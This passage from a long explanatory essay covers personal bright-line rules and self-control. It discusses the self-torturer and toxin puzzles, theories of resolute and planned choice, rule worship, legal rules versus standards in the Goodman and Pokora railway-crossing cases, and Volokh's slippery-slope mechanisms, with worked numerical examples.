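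Wang and Monterosso mention other evidence that fits Ainslie's story of the smoker and the angel. In drug addiction and problem gambling, for instance, people with too little or too much confidence in their self-control are more likely to fail later. The story predicts this because neither group sees today's choice as deciding anything. But people with severe addictions may have low confidence because they accurately expect to fail, and overconfident people may fail because they enter more tempting situations.

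Smokers who receive a small daily payment for proven abstinence are more likely to abstain throughout their treatment, so neither irresistible cravings nor a hopeless view of oneself can be the whole cause of smoking. But the payment gives smokers a reason to refuse today's cigarette that doesn't depend on whether they expect to abstain in the future, so its success doesn't show whether such expectations matter.

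### The links that lack a test

Ainslie's explanation of a bright line depends on several assumptions all being true. One is that people become more patient when they consider a series of choices together, which experiments support fairly well, at least for money and food. Another is that people treat today's choice as a sign of later ones without being prompted. The only evidence for this is the small effect of a suggestion and the puzzling behavior of Schuhr's students.

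The remaining steps concern lines in particular. Breaking a clear rule should lower a person's expectations more than breaking a vague one, and those lowered expectations, rather than shame or craving, should make her give up. A trial could check both steps by assigning people with no strong preference to a limit of zero or a small daily limit, and asking them after each slip how likely they think they are to keep the rule next week. If Ainslie is right, people with the zero limit should lower their forecasts more after a slip, and should slip less often because of it. None of the experiments above made that comparison.

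None of them measured a change in what people value, either. About two-thirds of smokers want to quit, and one who relapses usually still does, so relapse doesn't usually mean that a smoker's values have changed. No trial has followed people whose values have already shifted, like Gandhi's after fifty pills. A closer test would ask people such as Mary and Jane, who both object to factory farming, how much they still mind it each year. If Mary's objection faded faster than Jane's, that would be evidence that a strict rule protects a value as well as a habit. Researchers would still have to rule out that Jane chose the strict rule because she cared more to begin with.

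## Is it rational to keep a rule when one exception would do no harm?

Someone who believes that one lapse will lead to others has a reason to keep her rule. It is harder to say why she should keep it when she knows that this exception would do no harm by itself. Philosophers have debated this question largely through a thought experiment that resembles the story of Gandhi's pills, except that the person's values never change.

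Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagines a medical device that passes electric current through the body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and the increase in current from one setting to the next is too small to feel. A man agrees to wear it. Each week he may try out the settings and compare them, after which the dial goes back to where it was. He can then leave it there or turn it up by one, and he gets $10,000 each time he turns it up. He can never turn it down again.

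He can't feel any difference between one setting and the next, so every week he seems to have $10,000 to gain and nothing to lose. But settings that are far apart do feel different, and the highest are so painful that he would give back his whole fortune, by then up to $10 million, to return to 0. He prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000. These preferences run in a circle, so they can't be ranked from best to worst. The standard theory of rational choice requires such a ranking, so by that theory the man is irrational. Yet each of his preferences seems ordinary. Quinn thought that most of us resemble him in some way, since we like to eat but also care about how we look.

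Governments can face the same problem. The University of Reading's *Why long-term climate choices are hard to make* (2026) gives the example of a slightly higher tax on British flights, which might put some people out of work and would make a negligible difference to the climate. Many other climate policies look equally pointless when a government considers them one at a time.

### Is every step really harmless?

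Some philosophers reply that at least one of the steps must not be worth taking. The blog Philosophy, et cetera (2016) argues that if a hundred increments of pain are worse than a hundred payments are good, then the average increment is worse than the average payment is good, so the man should refuse at least one of them. Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, compares the man to a society deciding how much pollution to allow. Some pollution is worth having for what it makes possible, but beyond a certain amount each further unit does more harm than good.

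Suppose each step adds one unit of pain and n payments are worth 20√n units to the man, so each payment is worth a little less to him than the one before.

| Setting | Value of the money | Pain | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 81 | 180 | 81 | 99 |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 121 | 220 | 121 | 99 |
| 400 | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 1,000 | −368 |

He does best at 100. Moving to 101 brings him money worth 0.9975 units but does him 1 unit of harm, so he should refuse. But if he moves anyway, he is only 0.0025 of a unit worse off, when even a whole unit is too small to feel, and the loss from the next step is hardly bigger. By 400, these small losses have used up everything he gained. The table also shows that his exact stopping place matters very little, because anywhere from 81 to 121 he is within one unit of the best result.

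This answer assumes that neighbouring settings differ in pain even though he can't feel the difference. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy argued in 1997 that he could detect it indirectly, by trying each setting many times and describing the pain each time. He might call one setting "slightly painful" 96.3% of the time and the next one up 96% of the time, and call the higher one "moderately painful" more often. Quinn had hoped for a case in which even this test would find nothing. Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012), in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, show that there can't be one. If neighbouring settings were alike in every possible comparison, 1 would feel the same as 3 because 2 does, and repeating this reasoning up the dial would make 0 feel the same as 1,000.

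Tenenbaum and Raffman still reject the standard answer, partly because of what it implies about single offers. They imagine Barry, who has chronic back pain. Researchers offer him $100,000 to take one injection of a drug that will make the pain imperceptibly worse, and he knows they will never repeat the offer. It seems he should accept. But if his pain is already at the level where the self-torturer ought to stop, the standard theory implies that he should refuse, because it evaluates each step the same way whether or not others follow. Tenenbaum and Raffman also imagine a self-torturer who forgets the earlier steps every week and doesn't know more are coming. He accepts every offer and ends in agony, and he seems unlucky but not unreasonable. Quinn's self-torturer differs from him only in knowing about the series, so that knowledge must be what gives him a reason to stop.

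A defender of the standard theory can accept the verdict on Barry and say that his mistake would be too small to matter. A second example is harder for the theory to handle. Suppose every cigarette gives the same pleasure and carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. Each choice is then like the last, so the theory can recommend only always smoking or never smoking. Somebody who wants to smoke a few cigarettes and then quit would be irrational, which Tenenbaum and Raffman find absurd. For real smokers, the pleasure probably varies enough to allow other answers, but the same reasoning applies to driving slightly too fast when late for a meeting, or leaving a child out of the car seat on a short trip.

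### Somewhere to stop

Quinn's own answer was that the man should choose a reasonable stopping point before he begins and then stop there, even though he will want to take one more step when he gets there. The choice is arbitrary, like Gandhi's limit of five pills. In the example above, 90 or 110 would do about as well as 100.

Tenenbaum and Raffman ask what would be wrong with breaking such a plan. A woman who means to stop at 25 could stop at 26 instead, with more money and no extra pain that she could feel. The philosopher Michael Bratman, who defends plans of this kind, argues that she should expect a much worse result if she abandoned the plan. He has her say, "I would then follow the slippery slope all the way down." Tenenbaum and Raffman don't see why she should expect this if she is rational, because the bottom is plainly unacceptable and she can stop whenever she likes. They grant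 that a person who can stop only at planned points should keep to the plan. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether the person can stop at other points. Someone who has often decided to play for ten more minutes and then played until sunrise has good evidence that she needs the plan.

Tenenbaum and Raffman's alternative begins with what they call vague projects, such as writing a book. An author has to spend many afternoons writing, but no particular afternoon is necessary. Someone who needs milk and has passed six of the seven shops on the way home must stop at the last one, but an author never reaches an afternoon when she must write or lose the book. To be rational, she must write often enough, and at any moment she may rationally put down the newspaper and work, even though reading one more article would do no harm. If she never works, her conduct as a whole is irrational,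 even though no single moment of it is.

The self-torturer has two projects, to make enough money and to live without much pain. He is rational if he ends up with both, and many stopping points would achieve that. This explains, without appealing to a plan, why he may stop at 100 when 101 looks slightly better. However, it doesn't imply that he must stop now. Someone who wants help at ten past midnight will learn that she may either go to bed or play for another ten minutes. In a post on the Brains Blog, *Rational Powers in Action III*, Tenenbaum denies that intentions about the future require anything beyond the ordinary requirement to take the means to one's ends. If so, a person has reason to respect a fence only insofar as she needs it.

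Critics also doubt that the projects are vague. *Do we have Vague Projects* (2016), a later post on *Philosophy, et cetera*, points out that an author usually wants to write the best book she can, rather than one that meets some vague standard of adequacy. Elson (2016), in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects*, argues that Tenenbaum and Raffman's reasoning fails for most such projects and for the self-torturer. If the puzzle is only a version of the ancient one about how many grains make a heap, it gives no reason to revise the theory of rational choice. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, finds both the planning answer and the one about vague projects incomplete.

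Chrisoula Andreou accepts in *Choosing Well* (2023) that the man may rationally prefer each setting to the one below it. But she argues that he also sorts the settings into broad categories, such as terrible, good and fantastic, and that his ranking of these categories isn't circular. He would be irrational to end up in a lower category when a higher one was available, so he must settle for a setting in the fantastic range, although he would always prefer the next one up. Unlike vague projects, this argument requires him to stop, though the categories may have blurry boundaries.

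Budolfson objects that none of this advice helps someone wearing the device. Trying out a pain for an afternoon doesn't show what living with it for years would be like, or how much the money would make up for it, so at 0 the man can't say where the fantastic range is. Budolfson's advice is to keep going until he can tell that he has passed the best point, and then stop. In the example above, a man who noticed this only at 150 would still net about 95 out of a possible 100. The advice is sensible because he still hates pain as much at 150 as he did at the start. It would be disastrous for Gandhi, who at 50 could look for signs that he had gone too far and find nothing that troubled him.

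### An intention that has already paid

Even a good plan may no longer seem worth following when the time comes to carry it out. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) illustrates this with a billionaire who offers a man a million dollars if, at midnight, he intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make him painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check his intention, and if he has it, the money will be in his account by ten in the morning. He doesn't have to drink the toxin to keep the money.

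Intending to drink seems easy until he tries. By the afternoon he will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make him ill. He therefore expects not to drink, and someone who expects to change his mind doesn't intend to drink. His son suggests a legal agreement to give everything he owns to his least favorite political party if he doesn't drink, but the contract rules out such arrangements, along with hypnosis. Kavka concludes that people can't intend whatever they want, just as they can't believe whatever they want, because their reasons for acting limit what they can intend.

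Kavka mentions that the man could possibly solve the problem by promising himself to drink the toxin, if he were one of those "strange people" who take pride in never releasing themselves from such a promise. Schelling had pointed out that people can always cancel promises to themselves, but in this case being unable to cancel would be worth a million dollars.

Gandhi's oath resembles the intention to drink the toxin. He could safely take five pills only because he meant to stop at 95. Once he is there, he already has the five million dollars, and refusing the sixth pill would cost him another million. He would still hate to end up at 0, but if he thinks he can stop at 90, his oath seems to be of no further use to him. The self-torturer at 100 has a better reason to stop, because stopping itself saves him from the pain.

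Edward McClennen and David Gauthier both thought a rational person could be bound by a plan in such cases. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), McClennen compared ways of dealing with a series of choices. A myopic chooser takes whatever looks best at each moment. If he treats every imperceptible step as harmless, he ends at 1,000 with a net result of −368 in the example above. A sophisticated chooser predicts this and never touches the dial, so he gets 0. A resolute chooser decides to stop at 100 and does so because he decided to. He gets 100 without having to pay a friend to hold him to it. McClennen thought a theory of rationality should not condemn the person who does best by his own standards.

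Gauthier (1994) proposed that a person should carry out a plan as long as doing so leaves him better off than if he had never adopted it. By this test the man should drink the toxin, since a million dollars and a day of illness are better than neither, and because he knows this he can intend to drink it. But someone who threatens a revenge that would also hurt him, and whose enemy ignores the threat, may drop it, because carrying it out would leave him worse off than if he had never made it.

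Derek Parfit objected that people can benefit from becoming someone who will later act irrationally, but this doesn't make the later act rational. In the afternoon, the man already has the money and only has to decide whether to be ill. Gauthier's answer depends on judging an act by the way of deciding that produced it. Anyone who thinks reasons for an act must come from what the act itself will achieve need not accept this.

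### Regret, and not reopening the question

Bratman objected to resolute choice on other grounds. According to Alberts in *Bratman on Intending*, Bratman thought it too restrictive because it doesn't let people act on a new ranking of their options. But he also thought sophisticated choice goes wrong when a person should clearly stick to a plan despite what she wants at the moment.

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman starts from the fact that thinking takes time and that people need to coordinate with others and with their own later actions. He imagines going to the theatre instead of a piano concert and finding that the tickets cost more than he expected. If he reconsidered, he might rightly choose the concert. But reconsidering has drawbacks, especially if he has arranged other things around the play, so it can be reasonable to go in anyway. He usually doesn't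 weigh these drawbacks either, and relies on a habit of reconsidering some things and not others. For Bratman, whether it is reasonable to go in without reconsidering depends on how well that habit works in the long run.

This explains why people shouldn't keep reopening their plans, but the player at midnight has plenty of time to think. For such cases, Bratman added a test of regret in his late-1990s essay *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*. The player should ask how she will feel when the plan is over. At breakfast, she will be sorry if she broke her limit and glad if she kept it, so she has reason to keep it now. The man with the toxin won't be sorry the next evening that he poured it away, so the test gives him no reason to drink it. Bratman's test separates two cases that resolute choice treats alike, and most people agree with his judgment of them.

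Richard Holton, in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), put more weight on what happens when a person reconsiders. He defines a resolution as an intention formed to withstand desires that a person expects to have. Temptation often affects her judgment as well as her desires, so that at midnight she sincerely believes another ten minutes would be best. If she reconsiders then, she will probably give in, and her reasoning will seem sound to her. Strength of will is therefore largely the skill of not reconsidering, though she can remind herself of her resolution without weighing it again. Ainslie's resolve, by contrast, is supposed to survive a fresh comparison of the rewards.

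Holton's view fits the experience of people who find that they give in once they start arguing with themselves. But a resolution not to reconsider will protect a foolish plan as well as a wise one. Holton answers that a person should reconsider when circumstances have changed enough to defeat the purpose of the resolution. This allows exceptions, though she must be able to notice such a change without reconsidering the whole plan. Hinchman (2017), in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, finds a deeper difficulty in both Bratman and Holton. If a person would drop her plan if she thought it over, it is hard to see why her present judgment shouldn't settle what is rational for her. Hinchman answers that people who commit themselves expect their later selves to see the action as part of a continuing story and to be "swept along" by it.

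### Rule worship

In 1956, the philosopher J. J. C. Smart raised a similar problem for moral rules. He was criticising utilitarians who hold that people should follow whichever rules have the best results overall. If following such a rule on one occasion would do more harm than breaking it, Smart asked, why should someone who cares about results follow it? He called following it anyway "rule worship". The charge also applies to Jane when she turns down the leftover steak.

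The best reply is that Jane can't limit her exceptions to the harmless ones, only to those that seem harmless to her. Hill (2007), in *The Importance of Moral Rules and Principles*, draws this lesson from David Hume. If a rule allowed an exception whenever somebody judged, rightly or wrongly, that breaking it would do more good, it would work only as advice, and nobody else could count on it.

Suppose Jane meets twenty situations in a year where an exception looks harmless. In fifteen of them she is right, and each exception gains her 1. In the other five she is wrong, and each exception loses her 5, perhaps because it makes her more careless afterwards. If she accepts all twenty, she ends up 10 worse off than if she had accepted none. Accepting only the fifteen would be best, but she can't tell which they are.

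Smart could agree with all of this. He thought that people should often follow rules without calculating, because they lack time or because their own interests distort their judgment. With these numbers, an exception is worth making only when Jane is more than five-sixths sure that it is harmless. Suppose that once, for good reasons, she is 99% sure. Her general unreliability no longer counts against the exception, and neither does the exception's effect on her later conduct, since that is part of what she is sure about. She can still say that she is better off as someone who never asks. But she has already asked, and that reply doesn't show what she would gain by refusing now. Holton would say that wanting the steak may have made her too sure. That is often true, but when it isn't, Smart is right that she should make the exception.

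Bratman accepts roughly this limit. To avoid Smart's objection, he defended habits only for people who don't stop to deliberate. McClennen's approach also covers people who do deliberate, see that breaking the plan would be better, and stick to it anyway. Bratman thought this was wrong for reflective people like us, though he suggested that it might suit the designers of an artificial planner with limited resources.

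Another answer starts from what makes people obey rules. Bréban and Jaffro (2025), in *Rules Within or Without*, argue that the economist Adam Smith doubted whether most people could keep a rule that was merely their own resolution, because distant rewards stir only weak feelings, which an immediate pleasure easily overcomes. Smith thought that moral rules work because people learn them from others' approval and disapproval, believe that they come from outside themselves, and often believe that God made them. People feel reverence for these rules at the moment of temptation, while the benefits of keeping them are still in the future. On this account, something like worship makes a rule effective, and a person who saw her rule only as a useful device might not keep it. This explains why people follow rules, but Smart was asking what justifies following them.

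### When the person's values have changed too

Almost all of these answers assume that a person still wants the same things when the time comes to keep the plan as when they made it. Tenenbaum and Raffman specify that Barry's preferences stay the same as his back gets worse. The self-torturer at 400 would pay to go back to 100, whereas Gandhi at 60 would pay nothing to go back to 95. If Gandhi's project is to remain peaceful enough, his idea of "enough" will change with each pill. Andreou's categories have the same problem, because Gandhi sorts the outcomes himself, and fewer of them will seem terrible to him as he takes more pills.

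Bratman's test of regret fails in the same way. Gandhi will never be sorry that he took the sixth pill, so the test gives him no reason to refuse it. Hinchman's *What on Earth Was I Thinking* (2017) replaces Bratman's condition with one about trust. Someone who forms an intention expects it to keep "speaking for" her until the plan is complete. His earlier *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (2010) describes a "twice-future" self who looks back on both the self who planned and the self who acted. If a person expects that twice-future self to disown the plan, she can't sincerely claim this authority over her later conduct. This fits Parfit's young Russian, who expected to disown his plan and so relied on a legal document instead of an intention.

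Gauthier's test works better for Gandhi, at least for a while. At 95, he still wants the five million dollars for charity and hardly minds having lost five points. By the values he holds now, keeping the oath leaves him better off than if he had never sworn it and had therefore refused every pill. The test therefore requires him to stop, even though breaking the oath would leave him better off still. But it doesn't bind the Russian once he thinks like a landowner, because giving up the estates would then leave him worse off, by his new standards, than if he had never signed anything. After a change of values, a plan passes Gauthier's test only if it has brought the person something he still wants.

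Holton's view has an odd advantage here, because a person who never reopens the question doesn't consult his values, old or new. A man who has refused meat for thirty years may go on refusing it long after he has stopped caring about animals, provided that nothing makes him think about it. Once he does think about it, Holton can warn him that temptation distorts judgment, but that warning is meant for somebody who will later agree that he was tempted. Gandhi at 95 percent will never agree that he was, and he can't avoid the question because the man with the pills asks it every time.

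## When is a bright-line rule better than a standard?

Jane refuses all meat, while Mary decides meal by meal. Lawmakers choose between the same two approaches, and they can learn from thousands of cases how each works. With a bright-line rule such as a speed limit, a legislature decides what counts as too fast before anyone sets out. Under a standard such as "drive at a reasonable speed", a driver has to guess what the law requires on a wet road at dusk, and a judge or jury decides afterwards whether his speed was reasonable.

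American courts tried both approaches at railway crossings, where a wrong guess could kill the driver.

### Getting out to look

Nathan Goodman was driving a truck in daylight towards a railway crossing he knew. According to his widow, a railway building hid the line until he was about twenty feet from the nearest rail. He had slowed to five or six miles an hour, but a train going at least sixty hit and killed him. His widow sued the railway, and a jury and an appeals court both found for her.

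Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes (1927) reversed that judgment for the Supreme Court in *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman*. He reasoned that a man who drives onto a railway track knows he must stop for the train, because the train won't stop for him, and that if he can't otherwise be sure no train is dangerously near, he must stop and get out of his vehicle. Holmes accepted that juries usually decide whether somebody took due care, but he thought a clear standard of conduct should be "laid down once for all by the Courts." Lawyers would now call his "standard" a rule, because it fixed in advance what drivers had to do.

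Seven years later, the U.S. Supreme Court heard the case of John Pokora, an ice dealer in Springfield, Illinois. Box cars standing on the first of four tracks blocked his view of the main line. He stopped, looked and listened, heard no bell or whistle, and drove on. A passenger train hit him at 25 to 30 miles an hour. The trial judge ruled that Pokora's own carelessness defeated his claim and did not let the jury decide the case. An appeals court upheld the ruling, relying on Holmes's opinion.

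Justice Benjamin Cardozo noted that few drivers ever get out to look, and that following the rule might have put Pokora in more danger. If he had needed fifteen seconds to walk back, climb up and start the truck, a train going thirty miles an hour that was 660 feet away when he looked would have reached the crossing as he did. If he had left the truck beside the box cars, a locomotive might have pushed the cars into it. If he had left it at the curb, the longer walk would have made his look even less useful. The court sent the case back for a jury to decide and limited the earlier decision.

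Cardozo still thought that Goodman's widow should have lost, because her husband had eighteen feet in which he could plainly have seen the train and did not look. He also accepted that courts may sometimes declare a fixed requirement, if no reasonable person could dispute that failing to meet it is careless. But he thought such requirements should come from how careful people already behave, and he distrusted "rules artificially developed, and imposed from without." Drivers had long been used to looking along a track before crossing it, but they hardly ever left a truck in traffic to walk ahead.

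Holmes's rule was also less of a bright line than it sounds. Anybody can tell whether a driver got out of the car, but he had to do so only if he couldn't otherwise be sure whether a train was near, and he had to judge that from his seat. Pennsylvania and some other states had a plainer rule that required every driver to stop, look and listen, however clear the crossing. Most state courts required drivers to look and listen, and generally let the jury decide whether a careful driver would also have stopped.

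### Paying before or paying afterwards

Holmes and Cardozo disagreed about who should work out what care requires, and when. The legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treated this as a question of cost. A rule usually costs more to create, because somebody must work out its content before any case arises. A standard usually costs more to use, because each person has to predict how a court will apply it, and the court then has to work out what it required. Because this work is repeated for each case, whether a rule costs less overall depends largely on how many similar cases arise.

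Suppose a state would spend $200,000 on studies and hearings to write a detailed rule for crossings, or $10,000 to enact the standard "take reasonable care." Each lawsuit would then cost $500 to decide under the rule and $5,000 under the standard.

| Lawsuits | Total cost with the rule | Total cost with the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $205,000 | $60,000 |
| 42 | $221,000 | $220,000 |
| 43 | $221,500 | $225,000 |
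| 1,000 | $700,000 | $5,010,000 |

The rule becomes cheaper than the standard at the forty-third lawsuit. For an accident that happens once in a generation, the state would do better with the standard.

These totals don't include the cost of mistakes. If a wrong result does $20,000 of harm, and the rule gives the wrong result in 10% of cases and juries do in 2%, a case costs $2,500 on average under the rule and $5,400 under the standard. The rule then becomes cheaper at the sixty-sixth case. If the rule is wrong in 30% of cases, each case costs $6,500 on average and the rule never becomes cheaper. A rule is therefore better for frequent cases only if the cases are similar enough. Crossing accidents were common in the 1930s, but Cardozo thought they differed too much for one precaution to suit them all.

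Few of the decisions a rule simplifies are made in court, since every driver who reaches a crossing has to decide what to do there. If a rule saves one cent's worth of thought per crossing, and drivers make twenty million crossings a year, it saves $200,000 a year, which equals the cost of writing it. Kaplow adds that people who can easily find out what the law requires are more likely to comply. Under a standard, some drivers will take too little care and others will waste time on needless precautions.

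A standard also gives people a reason to exaggerate. A driver knows better than the court how hard it would have been to take more care, and he gains by overstating the difficulty. A rule that requires everyone to stop removes that incentive.

*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) distinguishes how detailed a law is from whether its content is set before or after people act. The timing determines whether the law is a rule or a standard. A tax code is a set of rules, though hardly anyone can remember all of it. Schelling's permission to smoke only after the evening meal was also a rule, since he had fixed it in advance, but an early Thanksgiving dinner showed that its boundary was unclear. A bright line has to be simple as well as fixed in advance, so it will fit some cases worse than a longer rule would.

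### Following a rule where it does no good

Suppose a restaurant bans dogs because some bark and bother the diners. The ban is over-inclusive because it keeps out an old dog that would sleep under the table, and under-inclusive because it lets in a screeching parrot. Holmes's rule had both faults. It required Pokora to get out where this would not have helped him, and it allowed a driver to get out, see nothing, and then cross without looking again.

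*Three Concepts of Rules* (Moore 1991) explains that the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer thought every rule has these faults. Schauer saw a rule as an entrenched generalization, meaning that people treat it as a reason to act even in cases where it does not serve its purpose. A waiter who turns away the sleeping dog is following a rule. If he admits any dog that seems quiet, he is applying a different rule, which bans only annoying dogs and leaves him to decide which those are. Schauer concluded that people who may add exceptions whenever they see a good reason no longer have a rule.

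This account describes what following a rule involves but leaves open whether doing so is sensible or only the rule worship that Smart complained of. Moore also doubts that it covers every kind of rule. For someone who thinks killing innocent people is wrong in itself, "don't kill the innocent" is not a means to some further goal, so the rule has no separate purpose that it could fail to serve. Personal rules can be of either kind. If Jane avoids meat to reduce animal suffering, her rule is over-inclusive when it makes her refuse a leftover steak, but not if she thinks eating animals is wrong in itself, because then refusing the steak is what she is aiming at.

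### A rule about chocolate

The legal essay *Self-Formalism, Precedent, and the Rule of Law* asks whether a person's own rule about chocolate is a real rule if she reconsiders it each time.

On Schauer's account, a rule exists only for people who treat it as one. Someone who says she has given up chocolate, but eats it whenever the reasons for eating it seem better, has no such rule. But Schauer also thought that having a rule was a matter of degree, and he measured a rule's strength by how often it requires something different from what the person would have done without it.

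Suppose a woman is offered chocolate a hundred times a year and would accept forty times without a rule. If she refuses every time, her rule has changed forty choices. If she makes exceptions only for unusual offers, such as her grandmother's cake, and does so five times, it has changed thirty-five. If she decides each offer on its merits, it has changed none. A rule against chocolate would do almost nothing for someone who dislikes it and would have refused anyway, however faithfully she kept the rule.

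Reconsidering each offer doesn't have to make the rule useless, because she can count the rule itself as a reason to refuse. She might accept chocolate only when the occasion is special enough to outweigh a strong presumption against it. She would then think about each of the forty offers and still refuse most of them. The drawback is that she would have to judge how special each occasion was while wanting the chocolate, and Ainslie expects arguments about special occasions to weaken a rule.

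The Supreme Court is in a similar position because no higher court can make it follow its own decisions, and it limited Holmes's rule after only seven years. But Cardozo had to explain in public why the rule was bad, and a railway's lawyers had every reason to defend it, whereas the person who makes an exception for her grandmother's cake has to persuade only herself.

### The case for judging case by case

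The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued against relying too much on rules in *Problems with Rules* (1995). He granted that rules save time and limit bias and favoritism, but argued that the people who write them cannot foresee every case and that circumstances change. People can also obey a rule's exact words while doing what the lawmakers wanted to prevent. And when a rule gives a result that officials find absurd, they may ignore it without admitting it, so no one can check the judgment they use instead.

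Sunstein defended casuistry, which means deciding a new case by comparing it with settled cases and asking whether the differences matter. A judge doesn't have to begin with a general principle, and judges who disagree about principles can often agree about the comparison. Mary could reason this way about the steak. She might remember that she once ate soup made from bones a butcher was throwing away, but refused a burger a friend had offered to buy her. Her friend has already paid for the steak and is about to leave it, so it seems more like the soup. She can reach this answer without a complete theory of what is wrong with factory farming.

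Casuistry works best when there is a reliable record of earlier cases and someone to point out the inconvenient ones. Courts publish their decisions, and lawyers on each side look for precedents that favor their client. Mary has only her memory, and Bénabou and Tirole note that people tend to remember their successes better than their failures. Nobody at dinner argues against her eating the steak, either. She could write down each decision and her reason for it, and read the list before making another exception, though most people would find this a nuisance.

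### One mind in every role

In law, different people usually write a rule, obey it and judge whether someone broke it. A person with a personal rule does all three, so some of the advantages Kaplow describes become smaller. She doesn't need to publish her rule or pay lawyers to interpret it, and not deliberating over each chocolate usually saves her little time.

Frequency matters for other reasons when a person makes rules for herself. A temptation that returns every day gives her plenty of experience on which to base a rule, as Cardozo wanted courts to have. Someone who has lost many nights to a computer game understands the problem her rule must address, but someone who resolves on New Year's Day to get up at five, having never done it, is imposing on herself the kind of artificial rule that Cardozo distrusted.

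The largest difference is that a jury has nothing to gain from deciding that Pokora was careful, while a person tempted to break her own standard wants a particular verdict. Like a driver who exaggerates how hard it was to take care, she has a reason to make excuses, but she also decides whether to accept them.

Suppose someone keeps savings for emergencies and is tempted to spend them a hundred times over some years. Ten times she has a good reason, and spending leaves her 5 better off. The other ninety times she has a bad reason, and spending leaves her 2 worse off. A rule of never touching the savings gives her 0. Under a standard of spending only when she really needs to, she might approve nine of the good reasons and nine of the bad ones if she judges fairly, for a total of 45 − 18 = 27. But if wanting the money makes her approve half of the bad reasons, the total is 45 − 90 = −45. With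 these numbers, if she still approves nine of the good reasons, the standard beats the rule only if she rejects at least three-quarters of the bad ones.

Kaplow's point about detail suggests a third option. She could allow herself to use the savings only for medical bills and car repairs. If this covers six of the ten good reasons and none of the bad ones, she gains 30, slightly more than the fair judge could get for her. But she has to think of the categories in advance and will miss unexpected emergencies. She also has to keep them narrow, because she would soon be using a category such as "health" to justify a holiday.

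A person choosing between a rule and a standard is choosing whether to trust her earlier or later judgment. She is calm when she writes a rule, but she doesn't know the details of the cases to come. A standard lets her consider those details, but by then she may be too tempted to weigh them fairly. Rules suit choices that come up often, resemble one another and carry a strong, familiar temptation. They are less useful for decisions such as whether to change jobs or move to another city, which are rare, differ from one another and usually leave her weeks to ask other people for advice.

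A rule and a standard can also work together. Under the Pennsylvania rule, the driver always had to stop, but he then had to judge whether it was safe to cross. A shopper could likewise make it a rule to wait until the next day before buying anything over $100, and then decide whether it is worth buying. She can easily tell whether she waited, and by the next day she will probably want the item less and judge it more fairly.

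A delay also helps when a rule needs changing. Legislatures usually amend laws only for future conduct, so a driver caught speeding can't escape the ticket by getting the limit changed. A person who changes her own rule while she is tempted has in effect broken it. Beeminder, the goal-tracking service that reprinted Alexander's essay, makes users wait a week before an easier goal takes effect, so they can correct a foolish goal but can't use the change to avoid today's work.

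A week may be too long to wait in an emergency. Suppose a woman has sworn never to eat sugar, but years later she is taking insulin for diabetes and her blood sugar falls dangerously low. She needs sugar within minutes, and it doesn't take fine judgment to see that she should break her rule. Cardozo allowed courts to lay down a requirement only if failing to meet it was obviously careless. She could use the same test in reverse, and allow an unplanned exception only if refusing it would be obviously wrong to anyone, including people who don't want sugar themselves.

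## How do bright lines in law and public policy get worn down?

A legislature or court that allows an exception leaves later decisions to other people, who may see no reason to stop at the same place, whereas a woman who sets aside her rule against chocolate for her grandmother's cake will decide about the next cake herself. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh (2003) examined this problem for voters and judges who like a modest measure but fear that adopting it will help others adopt a drastic one. He thought it wasn't enough to show that a sensible line exists between the two measures, because other people may not draw it there.

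Volokh set aside cases where people fear their own later choices, such as smokers who keep no cigarettes in the house, but several of his mechanisms also work within one person.

### How one step makes the next more likely

A slide shouldn't happen if opinions are fixed and simple. Suppose 30% of voters want no cameras on their streets, 40% want cameras without face recognition, and 30% want cameras with it. People at each extreme prefer the middle option to the opposite extreme. The moderates can join the enthusiasts to install cameras, then join the opponents to block face recognition.

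Upfront costs can undermine a bright line. In another of Volokh's examples, 20% of voters oppose all cameras, 20% want only basic ones, and 60% want face recognition and a permanent archive. However, 30% of the people who want either kind of camera think they cost too much. A proposal for the full system would fail with 42% of the vote, while one for basic cameras would pass with 56%. A few years later, the cameras are already up, so cost is no longer an objection and 60% vote to add face recognition. The voters who wanted only basic cameras have helped to bring about what they most opposed, though nobody has changed their mind about surveillance. Similarly, someone who buys a games console for one wet weekend has also paid for every later weekend, which is one reason the people Schelling described kept temptations out of the house.

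A law can also change what people think is right. In 1979, the U.S. Supreme Court allowed the police to record the numbers someone dialled without a warrant. When Congress considered similar tracking of e-mail and web pages in 2001, most people on both sides accepted the earlier ruling as correct and argued only about whether web pages were like phone numbers. Volokh thinks it is often reasonable to treat the law as a guide to what is proper, because nobody has time to study every question. But people tend to forget the details. The Court had relied partly on callers seeing their long-distance numbers on their monthly bills, which had no parallel on the web. Someone who worked last Sunday to meet a deadline can make the same mistake if she forgets the deadline and remembers only that she works on Sundays.

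In another of Volokh's examples, a law shifts political power. Half the voters own guns and oppose a handgun ban by 80 to 20, and the other half favor it by 75 to 25, so 52.5% of all voters oppose it. The legislature then requires new buyers to take a slow, expensive safety course. Over the years fewer people buy guns, and owners shrink to 40% of voters. Even if opinion within each group stays the same, 53% of voters now favor the ban. Alexander's small religions lost their majority in much the same way. For one person, the nearest parallel may be a drinker who stops seeing the sober friends who would have talked him out of the next drink.

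Some steps are too small to draw much resistance. Few people own a .50-caliber rifle, so most voters won't study a proposal to ban it. They will follow politicians or newspapers they usually trust, and may think anyone who fights the ban is an extremist. Reporters also lose interest by the sixth or seventh measure in a series. The player who stays up for ten more minutes ignores small steps too, but a voter has a better excuse because one voter's attention would rarely change the result.

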